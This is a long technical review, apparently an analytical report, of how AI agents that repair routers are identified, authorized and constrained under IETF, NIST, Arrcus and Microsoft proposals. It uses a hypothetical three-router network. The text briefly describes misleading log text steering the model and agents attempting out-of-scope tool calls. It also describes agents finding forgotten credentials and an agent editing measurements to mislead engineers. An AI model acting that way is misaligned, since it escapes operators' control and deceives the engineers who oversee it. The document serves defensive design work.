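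Two approvals can conflict even if each was sound when the engineer gave it. Suppose Ana approves Change C for one agent and Change B for another, and the two changes together would take AS 64500 offline. If the gateway checks both requests before making either change, both pass. The gateway should therefore make one change at a time and repeat the checks before each. The record for Change B also needs a condition that another provider is still receiving the operator's prefix.

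A short gap always remains between the last check and the change. The gateway can lock the configuration during that gap, but a cable can still fail, so a confirmed commit is worthwhile even for a change that has passed every check.

Conditions can also be too strict. If the gateway refused Change A whenever any load rose by 1%, Ana would get a new request for the same repair every few minutes and would probably read each one less carefully. The operator should set each condition at the point where the change would do harm.

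### Logs and revocation

The gateway should log in to R1 with its own credential instead of forwarding the agent's token. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding tokens because a stolen token could then work on other systems, and many routers wouldn't understand the token anyway. The gateway can write the token's number, `7f3c91`, in its log next to the edit it made on R1, so that an investigator can trace the cost change back to the repair agent and Ana.

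The draft lists what such a log must contain at a minimum:

- the agent and the person it acted for
- the system, the requested action and the decision
- the time and a number that links related records
- any risk assessment that affected the decision
- any later revocation and its cause

The list doesn't include the approval record, so AS 64500 would have to store that too. Without it, the network could show that Ana had approved something, but not what she had approved.

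If the operator finds at 14:11 that someone has tampered with the agent, it can't wait for the certificate to expire at 15:00. The draft recommends that systems subscribe to security alerts using the Shared Signals Framework standard. The identity server would send an alert, and the gateway would have to stop accepting the agent's tokens, including any it had already checked.

Revocation does not undo changes already made. If the alert arrives after the gateway has changed R1 but before it has changed R3, the repair is left half done. The gateway should therefore restore the old cost on R1 when it cuts the agent off.

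### What the IETF draft leaves open

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, or running program, and assemble a scheme from standards that companies already use for other workloads, deliberately proposing no new protocols. SPIFFE and a related IETF effort called WIMSE provide the identities, OAuth provides the permissions, and the Shared Signals Framework provides the alerts. An operator could therefore build much of the example with existing products. The authors work for companies such as Okta, Ping Identity, AWS and OpenAI, several of which sell such products, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest in this approach.

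The draft acknowledges several gaps, including how a request in ordinary language becomes a list of permissions, which it places outside its scope. Ana asked the agent to deal with packet loss, and some person or system had to conclude that this called for a cost change on one link. For a network operator, this step is probably the hardest part, since a token can precisely limit the agent to Change C even when Change C is the wrong repair.

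Another gap concerns approvals in the middle of a task. In CIBA, the application starts the request, which suits cases where the need for permission is clear in advance, but not those where a gateway detects a problem partway through, for example after changing R1 but before changing R3. Kasselman and colleagues say such approvals may need further specification work.

The draft also leaves the format of the operator's policy and the criteria for compliance to each organization. It therefore doesn't specify whether an agent may make Change A alone, and deciding that requires a decision-authority scheme.

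At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's WIMSE group, several participants supported adopting the draft. One objected that it conflated definitions, and another asked whether agents could be kept separate from workloads. A third participant later doubted that every agent is a workload, citing an agent that has only a fixed name and password. This matters in practice because an agent that an engineer runs on her laptop under her own account wouldn't fit the example above.

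The group nevertheless adopted the draft. In September, a successor named draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced the July version by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption makes the draft the group's official work, but the text can still change and is not yet a standard.

### NIST's questions and the comments it received

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project on the same problem. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came out in February and was open for comment until 2 April. It consists largely of questions.

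One question is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. With the sample token, the agent starts with read access and requests a specific permission once it has diagnosed the fault. This partly solves the problem because nobody has to predict the repair. But the operator still has to decide in advance which requests the identity server may grant, and if that list allows too much, the agent can accumulate broad powers by requesting several narrow tokens.

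The authors also ask how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to bind its identity to a human's when a person has to approve. In the example, the signed token proves the agent's authority, and `sub`, `act.sub` and the approval fingerprint link the agent to Ana. Another question is how an agent might convey its intent. The token can't reliably convey intent, because any statement of purpose would come from the agent, which could be mistaken or misled.

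The paper lists three possible uses for a demonstration: office work, security, and software development. None is network operations, though an agent that takes security actions would face similar problems. The project would also leave out agents from untrusted outside sources at first, so its early results would offer little guidance if AS 64497 sent its own agent to ask AS 64500 for a routing change.

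NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session that Galluzzo is due to give on 10 November. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments through an online resource hub. Its project page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, using "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". The page still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments", and Galluzzo describes the project as planned. The project is intended to produce a practice guide based on working examples in NIST's laboratories.

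NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, draws on the comments and other discussions with industry. It describes people giving agents their own passwords, long-lived keys in unprotected files, and permissions that are much too broad. It also describes agents running under an engineer's local account. Any of these practices would defeat the design above. For example, if Ana gave the agent her router password, the agent could bypass the identity server and the gateway.

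The post also raises Nispel's concern that frequent approvals become a reflex, and mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of requests. For Change A, Ana could approve the trial at 20, the move to 100 and the conditions for returning to 10 in one message instead of three. The post gives no figures for how often any of these problems occurs, so it is better evidence of practitioners' concerns than of how agents are failing.

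### A fault at 02:14 with no engineer signed in

Suppose instead that the transceiver starts to fail at 02:14. The agent finds the cause within minutes, but Ana is asleep and her session has ended. The agent can get permission in several ways, which produce different records.

It could use a refresh token, a long-lived token that lets an application renew a person's access after she has left. The gateway would receive a valid token with Ana's name in `sub`. But she didn't ask for this repair, so the record would be misleading. Anyone who stole the refresh token could also keep acting in her name.

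At the IETF meeting in July, Paul Carlton presented the problem of an agent that needs a user's resources when nobody can contact the user. He wanted to avoid refresh tokens. Participants suggested several existing mechanisms, and some thought the work belonged in the OAuth group, but the minutes record no agreed solution.

The agent can also act on its own behalf. OAuth already supports this, and the token identifies only the agent. The record is then accurate, since nobody delegated the repair. However, the operator has to give the agent some authority of its own, which it holds every night, even when there is no fault.

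A narrower arrangement is a standing approval, the equivalent of ITIL's standard change. Ana's manager could approve Change A in advance for the link between R1 and R3, once per night from 22:00 to 06:00, and only if the load conditions hold. The approval would expire after 30 days. At 02:14 the agent would request a token under it, and the token would contain the approval's number in place of Ana's name. The gateway has to count the uses itself, because otherwise the agent could exceed the nightly limit by requesting a new token each time.

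For Changes B and C, the agent should wake the on-call engineer. CIBA doesn't require the engineer to be signed in beforehand, so the identity server can send the request to their phone. This takes longer, but the agent can keep collecting evidence while it waits. A half-awake engineer may also not check a filter edit carefully. The phone shouldn't depend on the operator's own network, as many staff phones did at Rogers.

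If no one answers, the agent should leave the filter alone. Customers affected by packet loss would wait longer for a repair, but that is generally better than risking a route leak that could affect other companies' networks.

### When a routing change cuts off the identity server

Suppose the operator rents its identity server from a cloud company, at an address in 192.0.2.0/24. Change A moves R3's traffic to that prefix from AS 64496 to AS 64497. Suppose also that an internal fault makes AS 64497 discard the packets, although it still announces a route to the prefix.

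The gateway makes Change A at 14:10, and from then on neither the agent nor the gateway can reach the identity server. Customers at R3 can't reach 192.0.2.0/24 either. The agent works out at 14:20 that setting the cost back to 10 would fix the problem, but its token expired at 14:14 and it can't get another.

Kasselman and colleagues argue that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry because agents renew them automatically. That is true while the server is reachable, but here the change the agent needs to reverse makes renewal fail. The draft doesn't cover this situation.

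A longer lifetime would help only partly. If a credential lasts for a period $L$ and the agent renews it halfway through, at least $L/2$ always remains when an outage begins, so a one-hour certificate is sure to last through an outage of up to 30 minutes. To be sure of covering the 26-hour Rogers outage, the operator would need a lifetime of 52 hours, but a thief could then use a stolen certificate and its key for more than two days unless an alert got through.

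The return-only token from earlier is a better kind of cached credential. The agent obtained it before the change, it lasts an hour, and it permits only a return to 10. The gateway must be able to check it without contacting the identity server, which is possible if the server signed the token and the gateway has the server's public key. The draft also allows opaque tokens, which the gateway can check only by asking the server. An operator should avoid opaque tokens for any credential the agent may need during an outage.

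The gateway could also have avoided the problem with a confirmed commit on each router. It would have made Change A with a 120-second timer and tried to reach the identity server before confirming. The attempt would have failed, so the gateway would not have confirmed, and at 14:12 both routers would have returned to a cost of 10 without needing a credential. This works only if the fault in AS 64497 already exists or appears within the two minutes.

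| Credential | While the identity server is unreachable | If someone steals it | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token for Change A | Expires almost at once | Five minutes at most, and only with the agent's key | Making the approved change |
| One-hour certificate | Lasts at least 30 minutes if the agent renews it halfway | Up to an hour, if the thief also has the key | Identifying the agent and reading data |
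| One-hour token for a return to 10 | Works until it expires | Can only put traffic back on the failing link | Undoing the change |
| Emergency account on each router | Works for as long as the router does | Full control until someone changes the password | Engineers only |

An emergency account is a local account that doesn't depend on the identity server. An engineer needs one if the outage outlasts every cached credential, or if the repair is something nobody prepared for. She also needs separate management access to the router. The operator should keep the password offline, raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it, and change it afterwards. Engineers should also practise using the account, as Cloudflare's staff did with their backup access.

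The agent shouldn't have access to this account, which typically carries full rights. NIST's post warns that agents pursuing a goal may find and use forgotten credentials, so AS 64500 would have to keep the password out of every file, ticket and log that the agent can read, as well as its instructions.

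## The Arrcus proposal for agents that repair routers

A token can limit the repair agent to one change, but the operator of AS 64500 still has to decide which changes the agent may make alone. Smith and Pai (2026) propose rules for that decision in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*. Both work for Arrcus, which makes routing software. They submitted it to the IETF in March 2026 as an individual draft, so it represents their views, not IETF consensus.

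Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed. This one lists two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, and both have passed. In early September, the document list of the IETF's *Operations and Management Area Working Group (opsawg)* showed only the first version, under related drafts rather than the group's own work. No renewed version seems to have appeared since, so the draft has probably lapsed.

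Smith and Pai write that their ideas come from running such systems on live networks, but they give no figures for repairs or failures. Without published evidence, the best available way to judge the draft's design is to work through cases.

### The model proposes and the program decides

The rules apply to a program that runs on a router, or has direct management access to one, and can change it without approval for each change. Suppose AS 64500 installs one on each of its three routers. The program collects measurements, such as error counts and the state of BGP sessions, and compares them with that router's normal values. When it finds an anomaly, it sends a structured description to an outside language model. The model returns a diagnosis and a proposed action in a fixed format, and the program checks the action against its rules before carrying it out. Smith and Pai use "agent" for the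 program alone, but this report still uses it for the program and the model together.

The model has no access to the router. If the program can't parse the model's reply, it calls an engineer. If the proposal breaks a rule, the program rejects it and may ask for another. The prompt summarizes the rules so that the model breaks them less often, but the program still checks every proposal.

This limits what an attacker can achieve with misleading text. A false log message might lead the model to propose deleting R2's export filter, but the program would reject the proposal. If the operator allows session resets, however, the program would accept a proposal to reset the session with AS 64496, because the rules restrict which actions the agent may take but don't check whether its diagnosis is right.

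### How an action becomes permitted

The developer writes an action registry, a fixed catalogue of everything the agent can do. Each entry gives the action's parameters, its risk level, and whether the agent can reverse it. The operator chooses actions from the registry for an allow list and can also keep a block list, which overrides the allow list. The program discards any proposal that doesn't match the registry, so the model can't introduce a new kind of action.

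In a new installation, remediation is off and dry-run mode is on, so the operator has to change both settings before the agent can make a live repair.

| Risk level | Criterion | Examples | With the default ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No lasting effect | Clearing counters, asking a neighbour to resend its routes | Agent acts alone |
| Medium | Temporary disruption that the network can recover from | Resetting a BGP session, switching an interface on or off | Agent acts alone |
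| High | Significant disruption or a lasting change | Changing a link's cost, editing a neighbour's settings | Agent waits for approval |

The ceiling is a decision-authority level because it sets the highest risk level at which the agent may act alone. The default is medium. For any action above the ceiling, the agent opens a ticket proposing the action and waits.

The operator chooses the ceiling, but the developer writes the registry and chooses the ratings in it. Suppose AS 64500 wants an engineer to approve every session reset but wants to let the agent switch interfaces without approval. No setting allows this. A ceiling of low would require approval for both actions, and putting resets on the block list would forbid them even with an engineer's approval. The operator would have to ask the developer to rate resets as high.

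The agent may perform only the actions on its allow list, and this limit seems to apply even to actions an engineer approves. AS 64500 therefore has to list the cost change even if it wants to approve each one. If someone later raises the ceiling to high for a night of maintenance, the agent can make any cost change without approval.

When several permitted actions might help, Smith and Pai want the agent to try the least disruptive first. It would start by only raising an alert, then clear counters, ask a neighbour to resend its routes, reset a session, switch an interface, and finally adjust a routing metric such as an OSPF cost.

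### Limits on rate, value and target

Each action may affect only one target, such as one interface or one BGP neighbour. A command that resets all neighbours breaks this rule. The program also limits how often the agent can act.

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour, across all targets | 5 | 20 |
| Actions on one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions on one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
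| Queries to the model per hour | 20 | 60 |
| Retries for one anomaly before the agent calls an engineer | 3 | 5 |

The program counts from the timestamps in its audit trail, so restarting it doesn't reset the limits. If it can't read those records, it should treat the agent as having reached its limits.

The registry can also restrict values, which a router's own access rules can't do for a single account. Smith and Pai suggest a range of 1 to 65534 for an OSPF cost. The next value, 65535, has a special meaning in OSPF and should need approval. The suggested range would still allow a cost of 1, which would attract traffic to AS 64500's failing link. The operator can override the range, and 10 to 100 would be enough for the link between R1 and R3.

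Some targets are always off limits because engineers may need them to reach the router. The program identifies a management interface by "mgmt" or "management" in its name, and a loopback interface (a virtual interface that often holds the router's own address) by "loopback" in its name or a name that begins with "lo". A link named `london-1` would also match, which is inconvenient but safe. Missing an interface that engineers need is worse. If AS 64500's engineers reach R1 over the ordinary link `r1-r3`, no pattern protects that link, so the operator has to add it by name. A broader rule forbids any action that could compromise management access, but the program can follow it only if it has a record of which paths the engineers use.

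The agent must also avoid changing the router while routes are reconverging, because the routers are already computing new paths and another change could prolong the instability. The program infers reconvergence when two or more critical anomalies appear together in measurements such as BGP session state, the number of OSPF recalculations, and the rate of forwarding-table updates. The rule would stop an agent from adding to a collapse like the one at Rogers, but it wouldn't have stopped the first change there, because the network was stable when staff deleted the filter.

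### Checking and reversing a change

Before each action, the program saves the target's state, and if it can't, it doesn't act. After acting, it takes new measurements and reruns its anomaly detection. If the target hasn't improved, the program restores the saved state and calls an engineer. Even a new problem at the warning level, below critical, triggers this rollback.

The program normally waits five minutes before raising the same anomaly again. It has to ignore that delay during the check, or an unrepaired fault would produce no alarm and look repaired. Smith and Pai don't specify how long to wait before the check. If the program checks ten seconds after a session reset, it could easily find most of the routes missing and mistake a normal restart for a failure, so the developer has to choose how long to wait after each kind of action.

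The rules for failed repairs also seem inconsistent. The agent must call an engineer as soon as a repair brings no improvement. It may not try that repair again unless the engineer re-enables it or the anomaly clears and later returns. But the agent is also allowed three retries before it must call anyone. The retries may be meant for different repairs of the same fault, but the draft is unclear on this.

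Unlike an agent in a distant data centre, an agent on the router can still read and restore the saved state if its change cuts the router off from the internet. But if the program crashes between the change and the check, nothing restores the old configuration. The draft doesn't require a confirmed commit, which would cover that case because the router itself would undo the change if it wasn't confirmed before a timer ran out.

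An engineer can create the same gap by pressing the emergency stop just after the agent has changed a setting, leaving the change in place unchecked. Smith and Pai insist that the agent obey the stop immediately, without asking for confirmation, which is sensible when the agent may be faulty. The audit trail keeps the saved state for at least 365 days by default, so the engineer can restore it by hand.

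### The five degradation levels

Smith and Pai also grade the health of the agent's own components. Their scale reverses TM Forum's, since Level 0 allows the agent the most freedom.

| Level | What has failed | What the agent still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything the other rules permit |
| 1 | Connection to the model | Monitors, detects anomalies and raises alerts |
| 2 | Notifications to engineers | Monitors, detects anomalies and keeps logs |
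| 3 | Storage for the audit trail | Keeps local logs only |
| 4 | Collection of measurements | Shuts down safely |

The agent may change the router only at Level 0. Without access to the model, it can't reason about a fault, and if it can't notify anyone, the engineers won't know what it has done.

Level 2 depends on whether the agent can deliver a message, but delivery is weak evidence that anyone has seen it. An email to Ana arrives at 02:14 and sits unread until morning. The agent stays at Level 0 and can keep making changes because its notification channels are working.

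The problem is harder when the agent's own action causes the degradation. Suppose an engineer has made a correct Change C, so that AS 64500 announces its addresses only from R1. The agent on R1 then misreads an error count and switches off the interface to AS 64496, a medium-risk action that it may take alone. The rest of the internet loses its route to AS 64500, so the agent loses access to the outside model and falls to Level 1.

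The check afterwards finds that the BGP session has closed, so the rollback rule requires the agent to switch the interface back on. But under the draft's Level 1 rule, "any component degradation disables all autonomous actions". Switching the interface on fits Smith and Pai's definition of a remediation action, since it changes the router in response to an anomaly, so the two rules conflict. A developer who followed the Level 1 rule would leave AS 64500 offline until an engineer arrived.

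The developer should exempt rollback from the ban. The agent can restore a saved state without advice from the model, and returning to a configuration that worked a minute earlier is less likely to make things worse than making a new change.

### Change A waits, and a riskier repair doesn't

Changing a link's cost is a high-risk action, so at the default ceiling the agent opens a ticket for Change A and waits. This rating is defensible because the new cost stays until somebody changes it and affects traffic well beyond that link.

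Change A is awkward to carry out even with an engineer's approval, because the rules let each agent change only its own router. The agents on R1 and R3 therefore have to propose half of the change each. If Ana approves R1's ticket but overlooks R3's, the repair is only half done.

The agent also can't try a cost of 20 before going to 100. Smith and Pai forbid sequences in which a later step depends on the outcome of an earlier one, such as draining traffic from an interface, modifying it and restoring the traffic. They argue that an agent can't reliably predict how the steps will interact or handle a sequence that fails halfway. Partial failure is a real danger, but the ban also rules out the trial at 20, which is itself a safeguard.

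Ana could work around it by approving each step as a separate action. She would approve 20, check the loads, approve 100, and approve a return to 10 once a technician has replaced the transceiver. If approved actions count towards the limit, those three would use up the interface's default daily allowance. The agent also might not propose the last step, because it responds to anomalies and a repaired link isn't an anomaly.

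The check after the change can also go wrong. Change A moves traffic away from the failing transceiver without repairing it, and OSPF's own messages still cross the link. If the program measures corrupted packets per minute, the number falls with the traffic and the repair looks successful. If it measures the share of packets that are corrupted, the share stays the same, so the program detects no improvement and puts the traffic back on the failing link.

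The agent on R3 also would not detect that it had overloaded R2's connection to AS 64497, because it collects measurements from its own router. The model is unlikely to predict the overload, because Smith and Pai advise against sending it topology databases or more topology than a request needs, to limit what leaves the operator's network. This precaution is reasonable for many faults, but a good decision on Change A depends on the network beyond the router.

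The agent can also get traffic off the link by switching off R1's interface to R3. This is a medium-risk action, so it needs no approval, and it comes before a cost change in the order of preference. A single agent can do it, because switching off one end takes the link down for both routers. This stops the corrupted packets completely, so the check would probably pass.

With the interface off, traffic takes the same detour through R2 as it would after Change A. If the link between R2 and R3 then failed, the routers would go back to the direct link under Change A, and customers would have a poor connection. With the interface off, R3's customers would have no connection until someone switched it on again. No engineer is awake at 02:14 to approve the cost change, so the rules make the agent more likely to choose the riskier version of the repair.

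Smith and Pai may have been thinking of a different fault, a stuck port, which can be fixed by switching the interface off and on again. But each action they allow can only reverse the interface's current state, so the agent would need two actions. AS 64500 can avoid the problem by leaving interface changes off its allow list.

### Change B may run without approval

If the session between R1 and AS 64496 is stuck, the agent should first ask the neighbour to resend its routes, which doesn't close the session. If that fails, it can propose Change B, a session reset. A reset is rated medium, so the agent may do it alone at the default ceiling.

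Further limits may apply, depending on whether the registry marks a reset as reversible, which the draft doesn't settle. "Irreversible" seems the right label because rollback can't repair the harm from Change B. A developer could argue for "reversible" because the session normally reopens by itself, and the description of medium-risk actions as recoverable might encourage that argument.

| | Reset marked as irreversible | Reset marked as reversible |
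|---|---|---|
| Severity of the anomaly | Critical only | Any |
| Resets of one session in 24 hours, by default | 1 | 3 |
| Warning in the log that the agent can't undo it | Yes | No |

Under the irreversible label, the agent can reset the stuck session once at 02:14 if the program rates the fault as critical. If the session sticks again at 03:00, the agent must call someone. This restriction is useful because a second failure within an hour suggests that the reset didn't fix the cause. The operator should therefore check this entry in the registry before enabling resets.

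The draft's rules for irreversible actions also contradict each other. Before every action, the program must save enough state to restore the target to its earlier condition, which is impossible if the action is irreversible. Read strictly, this rule would forbid all irreversible actions, but the draft permits them with extra limits. A developer would presumably save what they could, such as the state of the session and the number of routes, as a record for the engineers.

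The ban during reconvergence affects Change B too. When a session fails outright, the program may record one critical anomaly for the session and another for the surge of forwarding updates. The agent can do the reset if there is only one critical anomaly, but if there are two it has to wait until the updates settle. This is probably the right behaviour, since by then R1 has found its alternative routes through R2.

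Even with these limits, the agent needs less approval to reset a session than to change a link's cost, although the cost change is much easier to undo. The ratings make more sense as a measure of how long an effect lasts, since a reset normally ends by itself and a new cost stays until someone removes it. But duration is a poor guide to harm, because the same reset is minor on most nights but takes AS 64500 offline after a correct Change C.

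The agent on R1 can't tell these situations apart because the export filter that matters is on R2. A ceiling of low would be safer for a network this small. Changes A and B would then both wait for an engineer, who can check R2 first, but a stuck session might stay stuck until she wakes up.

### Change C is never available to the agent

Smith and Pai list ten absolute prohibitions. One forbids any change to routing policy, route maps or route filters, which rules out Change C. Another forbids deleting any section of the configuration, so deleting the whole filter would break both prohibitions. The list also bars the agent from changing login and permission settings, typing free-form commands, altering its own rules, and working without a functioning audit trail.

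An engineer can't approve an exception. If the connection to AS 64497 drops packets, the agent can diagnose the problem and recommend Change C in its message to Ana, but she has to edit the filter herself. The agent therefore can't make the sample change with the largest potential blast radius of the three. The rule would also have barred an agent from making the deletion at Rogers or the January 2026 policy change at Cloudflare. Engineers would still make such changes, and those outages showed why they need previews and limits.

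The prohibition can delay repairs in an emergency. If someone deletes the filter by mistake and R2 begins to leak routes, the agent is not allowed to restore the filter, even though the repair is obvious and the leak spreads further every minute. It could switch off R2's interface to AS 64497 instead, since that is only a medium-risk action, but this would disconnect a provider as well as end the leak.

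The agent is prohibited from shutting down all of a router's interfaces "simultaneously", but it could still shut down R2's one after another. R2 has only three links, to R1, R3 and AS 64497, and the default limits allow five actions in an hour. The checks between actions should stop the agent, so the protection depends on those checks rather than on the prohibition.

The draft's first principle, that human authority over the router is supreme, seems to conflict with the ten rules that no operator can override. The two are compatible if authority means the power to stop the agent and take over. Ana can pause the agent, shut it down or edit the filter by hand at any time, but she can't order the agent to edit the filter.

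There is a good argument for withholding that power. An engineer under pressure at night might approve almost anything that promised to end an outage, and an attacker with the engineer's password could approve something more harmful. In the Newark leak, staff at two companies agreed to raise a limit that was working as intended. A rule that nobody can relax during an incident prevents such decisions.

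The argument against it is that the operator may know more than the authors did. AS 64500 could test an agent on hundreds of filter edits, restrict it to removing one prefix from one filter, and show an engineer the resulting announcements before each change. Under the draft, the agent still could not make Change C, but it could reset sessions alone without comparable testing.

Smith and Pai allow people to amend the framework and call for a review before deployment, after incidents and preferably every year. They don't explain whether an amendment can remove a prohibition they call non-negotiable. The draft isn't binding, so an operator could build an agent that departs from it. The prohibitions are best understood as limits to set when designing the agent, that nobody handling an incident can change.

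### Five actions an hour on a thousand routers

The default limit of five actions an hour applies to an agent that works on one router. If an operator has 1,000 routers with an agent on each, the agents can take a total of 5,000 actions an hour by default, or 20,000 at the maximum of 20 per router. The draft does not cap the total. Smith and Pai also allow a central program to manage assigned routers, but do not specify whether those routers would share one limit.

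Most of those agents would have no reason to act in an ordinary hour. But they could all make the same mistake, because they may run the same software and consult the same model. If a new version of the model misclassified a harmless measurement as a stuck session, every agent could reset a session within a minute while staying far below its own limit. The reconvergence rule might stop the later resets, but only after the first ones had disturbed enough routes for other routers to detect the disruption.

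The same problem could occur in AS 64500 if the agents on R1 and R2 reset their sessions with the two providers at the same moment. The whole network would go offline, even though each agent had taken one medium-risk action on one neighbour, as the rules permit.

A shared limit would help. Each agent could request permission from a central service before acting, and the service could refuse a second reset until the first session had reopened. It could also cap changes across the whole network at, say, ten an hour and alert an engineer when requests from many routers arrived together. If an agent couldn't reach the service, it would do nothing. This adds a component that can fail, though the draft already disables changes when the agent loses the model or its notification channels. A separate group of drafts covers networks with several agents, including *Problem Statement for Observability,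 Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026).

### What the draft leaves out about credentials

The agent needs one credential for the router's management interface and another for the model. Smith and Pai forbid storing either in a plaintext configuration file. They recommend environment variables (values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts), hardware security modules or the platform's secret store. They also recommend that the agent encrypt its connection to the model and check the model's certificate.

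These rules protect a secret from casual copying but don't establish whose it is. The draft doesn't require a separate identity for each agent, so an operator could follow it and still give the same password to the agents on R1, R2 and R3, or let them log in as an engineer. It also doesn't require credentials to expire, so a password in an environment variable can remain valid for years.

The draft also doesn't call for the operator to restrict the agent's account on the router. It does call for several independent checks to enforce the absolute prohibitions, but both of its examples are parts of the agent's own software. An attacker who took over that software would bypass them and could do whatever the account allowed. If AS 64500 also loaded access rules on R2 that deny filter edits to that account, the router would still refuse Change C.

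The agent opens a ticket for Change A and waits for approval, but the draft doesn't specify who may approve it, how the agent verifies that the approval is genuine, or when the approval expires. If Ana approved a 02:20 ticket at 08:00, the agent could apply the change after the network's loads had changed considerably. AS 64500 could close this gap with the approval record and token described earlier.

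For every action, the proposed audit trail must record the anomaly, the full prompt and reply, the state before and after, and the outcome. It must also record whether the agent acted alone or with human approval, but the required fields include neither the approver's name nor the agent's identity.

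## Microsoft's access rules for network agents

The AI agents that help run Microsoft's cloud network can't change a router themselves. An agent diagnoses the fault, and then a playbook that engineers have reviewed makes the repair. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules behind this arrangement after eight months of live use. It refers to the operator only as "a major cloud provider", but all six authors work at Microsoft. The results are their own measurements, and they mention no outside audit.

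Every request from an agent in Microsoft's system identifies both the agent and the person it acts for, whereas the audit trail in the Arrcus draft does not identify both.

### Four kinds of actor

| Actor | Proof of identity | Changes it may make to the network | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Company login with a second factor | Any, with the required approval | Login and training |
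| AI agent | A person's token plus the agent's own identity | None | Authority from that person |
| Service | Its own managed identity | A limited set | Code review |
| Playbook | A system identity | A limited set | Engineers wrote and tested it in advance |

A managed identity is one that the cloud platform creates for a program. The platform manages the credentials, so nobody has to store a password. Playbooks get more trust than agents because playbooks run the same steps each time.

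Malik and colleagues describe agents as read-only, but their full table of permissions is less strict. It can be condensed as follows.

| Actor | Measurements and company systems | Network devices, through a proxy | Network devices, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Read and write | Read and write, with temporary elevation | Emergencies only |
| AI agents | Read and write | Read | No access |
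| Workflow engine | Read and write | Read and write | No access |

The agents can therefore write to the systems that hold measurements and to "corporate/DevOps" systems, which might include tickets and code. Each tool's policy limits these writes, and may allow only harmless ones, such as adding a note to an alarm. But an agent that could edit or suppress measurements could mislead engineers and other agents without changing anything on a router. An operator that copies the design should check these permissions as carefully as those on its routers.

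The proxy is a server that passes requests to the devices. The workflow engine, which presumably runs the playbooks, can reach the devices only through the proxy. If AS 64500 put its proxy behind R1 and a playbook cut R1 off, the playbook couldn't undo the change. An engineer would have to use emergency access, unless the playbook had used a confirmed commit.

### Combining a person, an agent and an incident

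Each agent request has a compound identity made up of an on-behalf-of token, the agent's managed identity and the execution context. Microsoft uses the on-behalf-of token to pass a person's identity and permissions along a chain of requests. The execution context includes the incident that started the work, the playbook involved and any time limits.

The agent can do only what all three parts allow:

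$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{context}}$$

The symbol $\cap$ stands for the intersection of sets, here the permissions they have in common. Suppose AS 64500 used this system and opened an incident for the failing link between R1 and R3. Ana, the engineer, may change any router, and the repair agent may read data and start approved playbooks.

| Request | Ana | Agent | Incident | Result |
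|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the load on R2's links | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Start the cost playbook for `r1-r3` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Start the cost playbook for `r2-r3` | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Write a new cost directly to R1 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |

Requiring permission from both the person and the program is established practice. Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* requires both for any application that acts for a signed-in user. The execution context adds a limit that changes with the situation, so the agent's permission to start the playbook can end when the incident ends.

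Microsoft also sells an operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, that combines identities differently. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent uses its own identity if that has the necessary permission. Otherwise, it asks an administrator for authorization to use theirs temporarily. The administrator's rights can therefore extend the agent's, whereas in the network system a person's rights can only restrict what the agent may do.

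The commercial agent can also write directly if the customer gives it the "Privileged" level. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends that a person approve each action during production incidents, yet new incident response plans start in autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without waiting for approval. Two Microsoft products can both use on-behalf-of tokens but give an agent very different authority.

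The compound identity works only while the person has an active session. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem for incidents outside working hours. If the transceiver on R1 failed at 02:14, after Ana had signed out, the agent might be unable even to read the error counts, because reading also requires the compound identity. A three-router operator could have this problem every night, though it would be rare at a large provider with engineers on shift all night. In its general guidance, Microsoft suggests that an application use its own identity for background work overnight, but the network system's rules forbid this for agents.

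### The six checks on a request

The rules have five layers, which cover the whole platform, a tool, a function within the tool, the values given to that function, and the execution context. The authorization engine checks the compound identity first and then goes through the layers in that order. If the repair agent asked to start the playbook for Change A, the checks could run like this:

1. **Identity:** Ana's token is fresh and the agent's managed identity is valid.
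2. **Platform:** Ana and the agent belong to a group that may use the system.
3. **Tool:** The agent's role includes the workflow engine.
4. **Function:** The role may start a playbook but may not edit one.
5. **Parameters:** The link is `r1-r3` and the cost is 20 or 100.
6. **Context:** The incident is open, it concerns that link, and the request falls within the time window.

Any check can refuse the request, and the engine also refuses any request that no policy mentions. It returns the most specific reason for a refusal, such as a forbidden link, to help engineers fix faulty policies. It doesn't reveal the other rules, which makes them harder for an attacker to work out.

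The system also hides tools from the language model if the agent isn't supposed to use them. Malik and colleagues found that agents still regularly tried to call tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated capabilities, so the system also has to refuse those calls.

Most refusals came from the parameter check, which compares values with text patterns called regular expressions. These patterns are easy to get wrong. One sample policy blocks environments that match `prod-.*`, which would catch `prod-east` but miss `production-east`. Another example uses `prod*`. As a regular expression, this means "pro" followed by any number of d's, including none, so depending on how the engine applies it, the pattern could block `profile-test` or let `prod-east` through. That example may use a simpler notation, but a tool team could make the same mistake in a real policy.

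Even a correct regular expression can't check whether a change would overload another link, and neither can a router's own rules. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that regular expressions can't express every constraint on what a value means.

The context check can limit how many devices a request affects, for example to ten. That limit would never block a request in AS 64500, which has three routers, so an operator has to choose a limit that suits its network. Even a limit of one device would allow Change C.

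### Policies written by the teams that own the tools

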